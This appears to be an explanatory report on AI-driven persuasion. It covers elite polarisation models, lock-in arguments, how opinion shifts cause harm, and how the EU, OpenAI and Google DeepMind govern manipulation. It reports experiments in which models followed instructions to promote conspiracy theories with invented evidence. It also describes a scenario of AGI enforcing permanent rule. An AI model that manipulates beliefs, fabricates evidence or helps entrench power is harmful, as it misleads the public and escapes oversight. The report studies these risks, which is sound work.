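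A single elite that can't predict what it will want has a reason to keep the public close to evenly split. For example, suppose that k is 25, that 60% of the public supports the elite's current policy, and that there is an even chance the elite will want the opposite policy next time. If it does nothing now, switching policies later will cost 25 × 0.1², or 0.25, so the expected cost is 0.125. If it first reduces support to 57%, it pays about 0.02 now and can expect to pay about 0.06 later. The total is about 0.08, so the elite saves money by weakening support for its own policy, which still has a majority.

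Cheaper persuasion makes this worthwhile in more situations. With the same even chance of a change, an elite facing a 90% consensus would leave it alone at k = 25, because breaking it up would cost more than the elite could gain. At k = 4, the elite would reduce the consensus to about 77%. Kunievsky proves that, over an unlimited number of periods, a single elite never moves opinion further from 50% and moves it towards 50% in larger steps when persuasion is cheaper.

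Kunievsky uses "maximal polarisation" to mean this even split, not hostile camps that refuse to listen to each other. The elite values a split public because it can easily change which side has the majority. If dividing people also made them hostile and stubborn, they would be harder to persuade, and the elite would lose that flexibility.

### Why two rivals might prefer a consensus

Incentives change when two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public then helps the rival, which can pass the policy it wants without persuading anyone. The elite in power may therefore try to move opinion into what Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock" region, where overturning the majority would cost the rival at least as much as the rival would gain.

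Suppose 65% of the public supports the ruling elite's policy, and there is an even chance that this elite will still want that policy when its rival takes over. A lasting majority then has an expected value of 0.5 to this elite in the next period.

| | k = 25 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share of the public an elite can profitably shift | 20% | 50% |
| Support needed to deter the rival | 70% | 100% |
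| Cost of raising support from 65% to that level | 0.06 | 0.49 |

At k = 25, building the larger majority is worth far more than it costs. At k = 4, it is worth only slightly more than it costs, and it becomes a loss if the elite values future benefits even slightly less than present ones. If k is below 4, no majority is safe, because the rival would profit from winning over half the public even if everyone began on the other side.

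Kunievsky's numerical results over many periods follow the same pattern. When persuasion is expensive, rivals can keep opinion in a stable consensus, and when it is cheap, they too push opinion towards 50%. This runs against Barnes's argument, because technology that makes an ideology cheap to spread also makes it cheap for someone else to replace. But the result depends on the rival getting its turn, and an elite that used a temporary majority to ban the opposition or deny it access to persuasive AI would not need a semi-lock region.

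### What Kunievsky's model leaves out

The model represents citizens only by their level of support and the cost of changing it. They don't talk to one another, join movements or become suspicious of whoever is trying to persuade them. A higher k could represent some resistance, but k is fixed, whereas people might become harder to persuade each time they discovered a campaign. A campaign could also move opinion the wrong way, which the equations rule out.

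Opinion in the model also stays where an elite leaves it until someone moves it again. But most of the effect of a political conversation with an AI fades within months, so an elite that moved opinion towards 50% four years before an election could not rely on it staying there.

In the model, only the elite in power can persuade people in each period, although real oppositions campaign all the time. Kunievsky also leaves out the damage a divided society can suffer, such as political violence or an inability to solve shared problems. An elite that cared about this damage would have less reason to divide people. The model uses no data, so it cannot predict what any government will do. But it does show that cheap persuasion need not produce a single entrenched ideology, even when powerful people control that persuasion.

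### MacAskill's case for lasting entrenchment

The philosopher William MacAskill thinks that the turnover of rulers and ideologies could end. *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass, which can take many shapes while hot but becomes rigid as it cools. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, describes the underlying claim, that history is flexible early and rigid later, as contentious.

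MacAskill develops the argument in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. An event has persistently path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone another way and its consequences last for a large part of civilisation's future. MacAskill accepts that the past has been in constant flux, but argues that history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. Rulers have lost control because they died, because they couldn't determine the values of the next generation, and because their institutions drifted from their original purpose. Rebellions, foreign enemies and new technologies have also upset their plans.

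Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might remove these obstacles. A world government could train an AGI to enforce a constitution and put it in charge of robot police and soldiers. The government could store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack would destroy it. As the working copies learned and changed, the original could check that their goals had stayed the same. Rulers might also extend their lives indefinitely, or design new beings that agree with them.

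The government would not need all these powers at first. If it could secure its position for 10 years, it might use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Persuasion has only a supporting role in this argument, because a ruler who can design citizens to be loyal doesn't need to persuade them. But persuasive AI could help a movement gain power, or keep it popular for the first ten years. By the time opinion drifted back, the movement might no longer need popular support.

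### Past ideologies did lose their hold

One objection is that earlier attempts at entrenchment failed. MacAskill's own examples include Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. She reigned for only five years, and her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. Hitler and Pol Pot destroyed their opponents at home, but foreign armies removed both regimes. MacAskill can answer that AGI and a single world government might eliminate these two weaknesses, mortal rulers and powerful enemies.

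This answer works less well for ideologies that change from within. The Soviet Communist Party controlled schools, newspapers and the police for about 70 years, yet lost power in 1991 without an invasion. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive any person, yet their values often change greatly. Computer software can also last indefinitely, but people keep altering it and it deteriorates. Hanson therefore doubts that an immortal AI would keep the same values, or that one power would manage to impose them on everyone. An AGI that checks itself against a stored original might avoid such drift, but nobody has built one, so there is no historical evidence on whether it would work.

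To keep any one set of values from becoming entrenched, MacAskill would like humanity to debate its values for a long period before making any irreversible choices, and he favours limits on how far one country can dominate. Hanson also warns that an authority strong enough to enforce those limits might be strong enough to entrench its own values.

Even when a ruling ideology loses power, the ideas it suppressed may not return. In the early 13th century, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, and about 200,000 of them died. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. The Church later lost its power to persecute heretics, but by then no Cathars were left to revive the faith.

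## How the content of an opinion and its spread determine the harm

Many entrenched opinions do no harm. For example, people have wrongly believed for generations that goldfish forget everything within seconds, but hardly anyone suffers for it. Other opinions can do harm without becoming entrenched.

Suppose an AI changes the minds of 20,000 people in a group of a million, or two percentage points. The damage depends on what those people now think.

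| What the 20,000 come to think | Share before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goldfish forget everything within seconds | 50% to 52% | Almost nothing |
| Violence against political opponents is justified | 1% to 3% | Three attacks a year instead of one, if one supporter in 10,000 attacks each year |
| They should stop taking statins, drugs that help prevent heart attacks | 8% to 10% | About 760 more heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years |
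| A proposal deserves a Yes vote | 49% to 51% | The proposal passes |
| Children should not have the measles vaccine | 5% to 7% | A single case can start a large outbreak |
| Their bank will fail unless they withdraw their money today | 9% to 11% | A bank with enough cash for 10% of its deposits cannot pay everyone |

A few supporters are enough to make violence a serious danger. The harm from refusing medical treatment grows steadily with the number of people persuaded to refuse it. Voting and vaccination have thresholds, so the same shift in opinion can matter a great deal near the threshold and very little elsewhere. A bank run happens only if many people act at once.

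### Violence needs only a few supporters

On 7 July 2005, four suicide bombers killed 52 people in London and injured close to 700, in a country of about 60 million. Support for violence is much more common than violence itself. Bhui, Hicks and colleagues (2012), in *A public health approach to understanding and preventing violent radicalization*, point out that very few people go as far as committing a terrorist act. The rate of one attack per 10,000 supporters is invented, and nobody knows how much a rise in support would increase attacks. Each new supporter probably adds a little to the risk, as each patient who refuses treatment does. But support for violence is dangerous even when almost everyone rejects violence.

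Ordinary persuasion experiments would miss this kind of harm. If an AI pushed one user in 10,000 towards violence, an experiment with 3,000 participants would most likely include no such person, and the average effect would be close to zero. If the same AI had 100 million users, it would push 10,000 people towards violence.

### Each patient who stops treatment adds to the harm

In October 2013 two articles in the medical journal *The BMJ* criticised statins, and by the following March most of Britain's national media had covered the dispute. Matthews, Herrett and colleagues examined family doctors' records in *Impact of statin related media coverage on use of statins* (2016). After the coverage, the odds that a patient would stop taking statins were 11% higher among people with no history of heart disease or stroke, and 12% higher among people with such a history. In the first group, about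 8% of prescriptions normally lapsed, so an 11% increase in the odds would raise that to about 9%. The increase had disappeared after six months, and the researchers found no sign that the coverage deterred new patients from starting.

To estimate the harm, the researchers assumed that people who stopped taking statins had a 20% risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event over ten years, and that the drugs would have cut that risk by 19%, or 3.8 percentage points. That means 38 extra events for every 1,000 people who stop for good, or 760 among 20,000 people. If two thirds of them restarted within a year without losing any protection, as the researchers also assumed, the figure would fall to about 260.

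Halving the number of people persuaded would halve the harm, regardless of where opinion started. Being able to reverse the change in opinion is also unusually valuable here, because most patients who return to their original view soon enough regain their protection.

### Measles and the threshold for an outbreak

A vote has the simplest threshold. Two extra percentage points of support would pass a proposal that starts at 49% but not one that starts at 30%.

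The threshold for an infectious disease depends on its basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of people one case would infect if nobody were immune. For measles this is between 12 and 18, according to *Seroprevalence of measles immunoglobulin G antibodies in Bahrain*. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects R₀ × (1 − p) others. An outbreak dies out when this number is below 1, so the share who must be immune is:

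threshold = 1 − 1/R₀

With an R₀ of 15, the threshold is 1 − 1/15, or 93.3%, so a fall in immunity from 95% to 93% crosses it. The table shows the average number of cases that would follow from one infected traveller. If each case infects R others and R is below 1, the total including the traveller is 1/(1 − R).

| Share immune | Infected by each case | Average size of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|
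| 97% | 0.45 | 1.8 cases |
| 95% | 0.75 | 4 cases |
| 94% | 0.90 | 10 cases |
| 93% | 1.05 | Can grow until the virus runs short of people to infect |

A fall from 97% to 95% adds about two cases per traveller, while a further fall to 93% makes a large epidemic possible. Harm also rises quickly as the percentage falls towards the threshold, so a society that stays slightly above it is not entirely safe.

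In the United States, the share of children starting kindergarten with their measles vaccinations also fell, from 95.2% in 2019–20 to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026). The country had more than 5,400 confirmed measles cases in 2026, the most in 35 years. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) reports that the Pan American Health Organization withdrew the country's elimination status in November because one strain had circulated there continuously for at least 12 months. Experts cited in Associated Press' *US school vaccination rates inch down yet again* (2026) blame turmoil caused by federal health officials, so AI is not the obvious cause.

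The formula assumes that the vaccine works perfectly, that everyone mixes at random, and that unvaccinated people are spread evenly. In fact, two doses protect about 97% of people, so 95% coverage produces only about 92% immunity, which is enough for an R₀ of 12 but not for 15. Vaccination rates also vary from place to place. In Texas, 94.3% of kindergarten children were vaccinated in 2024–25, but only 82.0% were in Gaines County, according to *Modeling the Impact of MMR Vaccination Strategies on Measles Outbreaks in Texas*. At an R₀ of 15, even with a perfect vaccine, each case would infect 2.7 others in a community with 82% coverage, compared with fewer than one at the state average. Persuading 20,000 parents in a few towns not to vaccinate could therefore do far more harm than persuading 20,000 scattered across a country.

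A large outbreak becomes possible once immunity drops below 93.3%, but it is not inevitable. In the simulations in *A health and economic evaluation of the spatial spillover effect*, cases rose mainly after vaccination had fallen by more than 15%, and a 5% fall made little difference. The size of an outbreak depends on where the virus arrives, whom infected people meet and how quickly they isolate.

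### A bank run depends on timing

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. Suppose it keeps enough cash for 10% of deposits, and all customers have equal balances. The bank can pay if 9% of them ask for their money today, but if 11% do, it has to sell loans and investments quickly, probably at a loss. The same 11% could leave over a year without causing trouble, because other customers would be paying money in.

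A bank customer who sees others queuing to withdraw their money has a good reason to join them, even knowing that the rumour behind the queue is false, because those who arrive last may get nothing. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed with a mathematical model how such a run can ruin a healthy bank. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank had real losses, but customers withdrew their money too quickly for it to raise more.

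A belief that a bank is about to fail needs to last only an afternoon to cause a run, so it doesn't help that persuasive effects fade over weeks. AI could make bank runs more likely if a popular chatbot wrongly told thousands of worried customers on the same morning that their bank was unsafe. Deposit insurance is a strong defence, since customers whose savings are fully insured have little reason to rush to withdraw them.

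### How a small shift in the average enlarges the extremes

Even a slight change in average opinion could produce many more people with extreme views. The idea comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, whose *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985) distinguished the causes of one person's illness from the causes of a population's rate of illness. The causes of the population's rate can matter more for prevention because, Rose argued, many people at a small risk often produce more cases than a few people at a high risk.

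Rose also co-wrote *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), which compared 52 populations in 32 countries. Where average blood pressure was higher, a larger share of people had dangerously high blood pressure, with a correlation of 0.85. The correlation between average alcohol consumption and the share of heavy drinkers was 0.97. Rose concluded that a population's whole distribution shifts up or down, including the extremes.

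Suppose opinions on political violence follow a bell curve, and persuasion moves everyone 0.1 standard deviations (SD) towards approval. The table shows how many people in a million would lie beyond various distances from the original average.

| Distance from the original average | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 SD | 158,655 | 184,060 | 16% |
| 2 SD | 22,750 | 28,717 | 26% |
| 3 SD | 1,350 | 1,866 | 38% |
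| 4 SD | 32 | 48 | 52% |

The share beyond 3 SD rises from 0.135% to about 0.187%. The proportional increase is larger for more extreme views, though fewer people are involved. The eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income moved average opinion by only 0.034 SD, but a uniform shift of that size would enlarge the group beyond 3 SD by about 12%.

These figures depend on the distribution keeping its shape, which it doesn't always do. *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women* found that, as average weight rose in poorer countries, thin women gained very little while heavy women gained much more. In *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, Penman and Johnson (2006) doubt that shifting the whole population is necessarily the best way to prevent adult obesity.

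The spread of opinions can matter more than the average. If the average moves 0.1 SD towards an extreme and the spread widens by 10%, the share of people beyond the old 3 SD mark rises to about 0.42%, three times the original figure. If the average moves by the same amount but the spread narrows by 10%, the share falls to about 0.06%.

Experiments suggest that AI does not shift everyone's opinions equally. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, although the average effects were similar in size. Promoting a theory more often made people think it might be true, while debunking more often changed minds completely. Rose's rule therefore gives reason to worry about small average shifts, but we can't use it to predict how many extremists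 an AI would create.

It may be more useful as a guide to prevention. Bhui and colleagues apply it to terrorism and propose that governments reduce grievances and isolation across whole communities instead of focusing only on suspects. They explain why they expect this to work better but do not test it.

### Persuasiveness multiplied by exposure

A very persuasive falsehood that few people see may do less harm than a mildly misleading story that everyone sees. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) describes how Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured the impact of stories about the COVID-19 vaccine. They define impact as a story's persuasive effect multiplied by the number of people who see it.

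To measure persuasion, researchers showed thousands of people headlines from 130 vaccine stories and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful. The researchers used this pattern to estimate the effects of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in early 2021, then combined the estimates with Facebook's viewing figures.

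Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false were more persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. According to CIDRAP, an American news service on infectious diseases, the flagged stories reduced vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccine reduced them by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

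The figure for flagged stories is so small because the average user saw very few of them. Facebook had about 233 million American users, and flagged stories were viewed 8.7 million times, an average of 0.037 views per user. In the survey, false claims reduced intentions by 1.5 points. Multiplying 0.037 by 1.5 gives a rough estimate of 0.06 points, close to the published one.

The most widely seen story was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after being vaccinated. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories together. The article made clear that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media probably never read past the headline, which implied that the vaccine was to blame.

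The absolute effects are much less certain than the comparison. People pay more attention to a headline in a survey than in a feed, and the estimates assume that the effects of many headlines add up. If both kinds of story lose the same share of their effect outside a survey, the ratio stays at 46. Facebook showed flagged posts to fewer people, so their small audience may partly reflect successful moderation. Unflagged stories may also be inaccurate, although many came from mainstream newspapers.

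A 2.28-percentage-point reduction among 233 million people would mean 5.3 million fewer intending to get vaccinated. The researchers' own rough estimate is that up to 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without these stories. The lower number is plausible because people don't always act on their intentions.

When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 when it could invent evidence. By Allen, Watts and Rand's reasoning, the accurate version would do more harm overall if it reached more than 2.6 times as many people. That might not be difficult, because fact-checkers would have no false claim to flag.

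A true event can be used to mislead people, as happened in Samoa before its 2019 measles outbreak. In 2018 two children died after nurses mixed their vaccine with the wrong drug, according to *What Arguments against COVID-19 Vaccines Run on Facebook in Poland*. Vaccination coverage fell to 31%, partly because campaigners on Facebook used the deaths to discourage vaccination and partly because the government suspended the vaccine for months. The outbreak killed 83 people in a population of 200,000. It ended when 95% of those eligible had been vaccinated, so opinion had evidently recovered at least enough for people to accept the vaccine.

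### How resharing multiplies reach

People who see a message may pass it on, so its final audience can be much larger than its first. Suppose a post initially reaches 1,000 people, 2% of viewers share it, and each share reaches 40 new people. Each viewer then brings in an average of 0.02 × 40, or 0.8, new viewers. If this number, r, stays the same, the total audience is:

total reach = initial reach × (1 + r + r² + …) = initial reach/(1 − r)

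Here the total is 1,000/0.2, or 5,000 people. This is the same arithmetic as for measles, and it has the same threshold at 1.

| Viewers who share | r | Total reach |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 0.80 | 5,000 |
| 2.2% | 0.88 | 8,333 |
| 2.4% | 0.96 | 25,000 |

Raising the rate of sharing by a fifth can make the audience five times as large, but only when r is already close to 1. If each share reached five new people, r would be 0.1 and the total reach would be 1,111 people. A fifth more sharing would then add only about 25.

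Most posts resemble the second case. In 2012 Sharad Goel, Watts and Daniel Goldstein studied seven kinds of online sharing and found that the vast majority of chains ended within one step of the person who started them. Even a popular post spreads more slowly over time, because friends of friends have often seen it already. An opinion reaches many people more reliably through a large initial audience, such as a newspaper's followers or the users of one chatbot, than through sharing.

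### Believing is not the same as sharing

Conversations with a chatbot are private, so they can spread an opinion further only if the user repeats it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 1,272 people in the later experiment with four newer models. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and said how likely they would be to share it. The researchers counted anyone who answered above 50 out of 100 as willing to share. Nobody published the posts, because the researchers did not want to spread false theories.

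When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the AI promoted the theory, willingness to post changed much less, even though several models greatly increased belief in it.

| Model told to promote the theory | Change in belief, in points | Change in share willing to post in favour, in percentage points |
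|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | +8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | +8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | +4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | −20.8 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, which explains its negative figures. None of the three increases in posting is statistically significant, but those for Claude and Grok come close, so a modest real effect is quite possible. In conversations where the AI followed its instructions, debunking changed posting about three times as much as promotion did.

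People may be reluctant to share a claim that could embarrass them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues favour this explanation, citing evidence that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. It would also explain why debunking made people less willing to post in favour of a theory even when it did not reduce their belief. In the invented example above, if a quarter of the people who would have shared the post decided not to, r would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 and the total reach from 5,000 to 2,500.

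This protection may be weaker for other subjects. Supporting a tax cut or sharing an accurate but misleading newspaper story carries little risk of embarrassment. People may also be less cautious in a private message to their family than in a public post. Artificial accounts have no reputation to protect and can share a claim even if nobody believes it.

The protection also doesn't prevent harms that can happen without anyone sharing the opinion. A parent can quietly refuse a vaccine, and a patient can stop taking a drug without telling anyone.

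### Could judging opinions by their content lead to censorship?

Whoever decides which opinions are dangerous may be wrong or self-interested. A government could describe criticism of its policies as a threat to public order. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that silencing an opinion means assuming one's own infallibility, and that even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth.

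For example, Facebook banned claims in February 2021 that COVID-19 was man-made. It lifted the ban three months later, after prominent scientists had called for a proper investigation of a possible laboratory origin. An AI that argued against every conspiracy theory would occasionally make the same mistake. In a study by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 91% of the theories that participants described were rated false in fact-checking, but 2% were rated true.

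Allen, Watts and Rand's results strengthen the objection, because much of the harm they found came from stories that fact-checkers had no grounds to flag. In early 2021, reports of blood clots in a few people after the AstraZeneca vaccine probably discouraged vaccination too. But regulators concluded that the vaccine could cause these clots, and several countries stopped giving it to younger people. A rule against accurate stories that reduce vaccination would have hidden a real danger.

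Removing content may also fail to reduce engagement with similar content. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) found no fall in overall engagement with anti-vaccine content after Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation. Facebook also removed some pro-vaccine content, and the anti-vaccine content that remained became more misleading and more politically polarised. Heavy-handed action can alienate people whose help the authorities need. Bhui and colleagues argue that British counterterrorism policy did this by treating Muslim communities as suspects.

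One reply is that people can assess how dangerous an opinion is without having to suppress it. A health agency can use the measles threshold to decide in which towns parents most need a doctor to answer their questions. Rand advises newspapers to ask whether a headline will leave readers with a false impression, as well as whether it is false. Allen suggests that platforms prioritize reviewing posts from the accounts with the most followers. Both acknowledge the tension with free expression, and a platform that reviews posts still has to decide what to do about them.

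Mill also judged speech by its circumstances. He wrote that people should be free to publish the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that they may deserve punishment for saying it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. American law makes a similar distinction. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the government can punish someone for advocating violence only if they intend to cause imminent lawless action and are likely to succeed. The same reasoning supports restricting speech that could start a bank run, where the harm may be complete before anyone can reply. It gives much less support for restricting doubts about statins, which doctors have months to answer.

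The objection is strongest for elections. Almost everyone agrees that a terrorist attack or a measles epidemic is bad, but people who wanted a proposal to pass will not see a rise in support from 49% to 51% as harm. Any official who ranked political opinions by danger would be taking a side. Methods of persuasion are easier to judge impartially. A ban on fake accounts, for example, can apply equally to both campaigns in a referendum.

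## How developers and regulators take reach and reversibility into account

Rules for advanced AI already use reach and reversibility, but in different ways. The EU's code of practice lists both among the features of a serious risk. OpenAI uses reversibility to decide which dangers to track most closely, and Google DeepMind uses a related idea, the speed of harm, to decide how well to guard a model against theft. A persuasive model could therefore count as a major risk under one set of rules and not be covered by another.

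### The EU's definition of harmful manipulation

The EU's AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which could affect society on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out a voluntary way to meet this duty. Every company that signs must assess four risks: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation.

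The Code defines harmful manipulation as enabling "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets may be large groups or a few individuals whose decisions have serious consequences. The methods include persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly in long conversations and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence.

This wording covers campaigns aimed at a whole electorate or at a committee of nine. It leaves out cases where a chatbot encourages an ordinary person to commit suicide, although companies must also consider wider risks, such as those to public mental health. The word "strategic" also seems to exclude accidental influence, such as the political slants that models from several companies share.

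Samwald and colleagues list six features that can contribute to a systemic risk. The examples in the last column are not from the Code.

| Feature | Meaning | Example from persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Capability-dependent | Grows as models become more capable | Newer models move opinion further |
| Reach-dependent | Grows with the model's reach | One edit changes a chatbot's answers to all its users |
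| High velocity | Can develop faster than safeguards | A false rumour starts a bank run |
| Compounding or cascading | Can set off other risks | Persuaded people persuade their friends |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Takes extraordinary effort to undo, or is permanent | A manipulated referendum changes the law |
| Asymmetric impact | A few actors can do disproportionate harm | One operator runs thousands of accounts |

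A risk doesn't need all six characteristics, so manipulation whose effects soon fade could still qualify because of its reach. The Code sets no number of users or length of time at which a risk becomes unacceptable, so companies must set their own limits. For each of the four named risks, they must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Under its timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026, though companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

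Article 5 of the Act separately bans some manipulative AI practices, but only if they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm". *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* uses a broader definition, partly because small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion among the dangers to evaluate, and an update in February 2025 still listed it (OpenAI, 2025). The second version dropped it in April 2025 (OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it assessed a new model's hacking abilities (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

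The second version reserves the closest tracking for risks that meet five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe and impossible to cause with older tools, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must also be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it at once or that there is no feasible way to remedy it. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.

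OpenAI says persuasion does not meet these criteria, without specifying which ones it fails. It adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. Instead of tracking persuasion, it relies on rules for how its models behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for the exclusion of persuasion, the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. He objects that a company needs to track a danger long before it becomes a problem. The earlier framework's "High" level of persuasion roughly matched the skill of a "country-wide change agent", which he considers too dangerous for OpenAI to leave to others.

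That criterion works better for judging particular opinions than persuasion as a whole. On the earlier statin figures, about 53,000 patients who stopped taking the drugs permanently would have around 2,000 extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years. This harm might be severe enough, but it would happen slowly, and doctors could persuade many patients to restart. A bank run could do its damage within hours. A manipulated referendum might be very hard to reverse, but the definition of severe harm counts only deaths, injuries and money.

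European rules have since brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Code and a California law, covers harmful manipulation. It sets out three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach there "exploratory". Unless regulators have received a fuller version, OpenAI appears not to have met the Code's requirement for measurable tiers.

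OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may address these risks better than testing them beforehand. This makes sense for influence campaigns, because a laboratory test can't show how many people a campaign will reach. But nobody can rely on a company's own monitoring to expose a slant that the company introduced.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does include a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" in a way that can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls this threshold exploratory too.

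Google DeepMind's security advice for models capable of harmful manipulation depends partly on how quickly they could do harm. Thieves who copied such a model could remove its safeguards, and the developer could not recall the copy even if people's opinions later recovered. Google DeepMind recommends the same level of security as for a model that could help people build biological weapons. It argues against much more expensive protection because manipulation would do harm more slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable when changed opinions do damage over months, but less so when they could cause a bank run or affect a vote the next day.

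Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tests for the threshold. In a study of 610 people in Britain, some talked with an AI instructed to change their view and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments. Everyone rated their opinion before and afterwards, and the researchers measured willingness to donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures but not detectably more effective than its predecessor, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

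Flashcards are a tougher comparison than a chat about a neutral subject because the cards can also persuade people. If the cards moved opinion by 5 points and the AI by 13, the difference would be 8 points. That fairly measures what the AI adds to arguments people could already read, but it understates how far the AI moved their opinions.

The larger study in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Results differed by country and by subject, which was public policy, finance or health. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that the AI was least effective on health, where researchers tracked its influence on which dietary supplements people preferred. A model that seems safe on one subject may therefore be dangerous on another. How often the AI used manipulative techniques did not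 consistently predict whether people changed their minds, so counting those techniques can't replace tests with human participants.

### What each approach would catch

| Case | EU Code | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Google DeepMind's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effect on a few people | Covered if they make high-stakes decisions | Not tracked | Covered if severe harm could follow |
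| Weak effect on millions | Covered if the influence is strategic | Not tracked, though misuse investigations might find a campaign | Probably missed, because the change must be substantial |
| Lasting effect | Relevant to the risk, but with no set way to measure it | Not tracked | Not part of the Gemini 3 Pro test |

The Gemini 3 Pro test was too small to detect a weak effect, even one that would matter across a population. It compared 421 people who talked with an AI to 189 who read flashcards. If it were as precise for its size as the eight-week experiment on basic income, its margin of error would be about 0.075 standard deviations (SD), more than twice the covert effect in that experiment.

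The test also measured opinions only before and after the interaction, so a change that fades within a week would look the same as one that lasts for years. Testing the same people a month later would help, but researchers normally explain the manipulation to participants before they leave, which may undo the effect they want to measure. They could delay that explanation when the arguments are accurate and about ordinary policies, but it would be hard to justify leaving people with false beliefs about their health.

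### Making a model truthful, or making it refuse

One safeguard is to restrict what a model will argue. In conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-4o with its normal safeguards tried to promote a conspiracy theory in 97% of conversations, the same share as the version without them. For a third experiment, with 818 people, the researchers instructed the version with safeguards to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

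The instruction cut the average rise in belief by about two thirds, to 4.55 points. The share of clearly false claims in favour of the theories fell from 23% to 6%. Arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before, lowering belief by 11 points, so they now changed belief more than arguments in favour did.

The effect shrank for two reasons. In about 15% of conversations, the AI did not promote the theory, and often argued against it once it began presenting facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points on average in those conversations. In the others, the AI argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect of the unconstrained standard version. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments explain slightly more than half of the reduction and non-compliance the rest, though Costello and colleagues give more weight to non-compliance.

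A person who wants to mislead people would leave the instruction out, so truthfulness has to be part of the model itself to be reliable. The fourth experiment suggests that this is possible. In it, the researchers told four newer models to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | Share of its claims that were false |
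|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and simply refused in another 15.6%.

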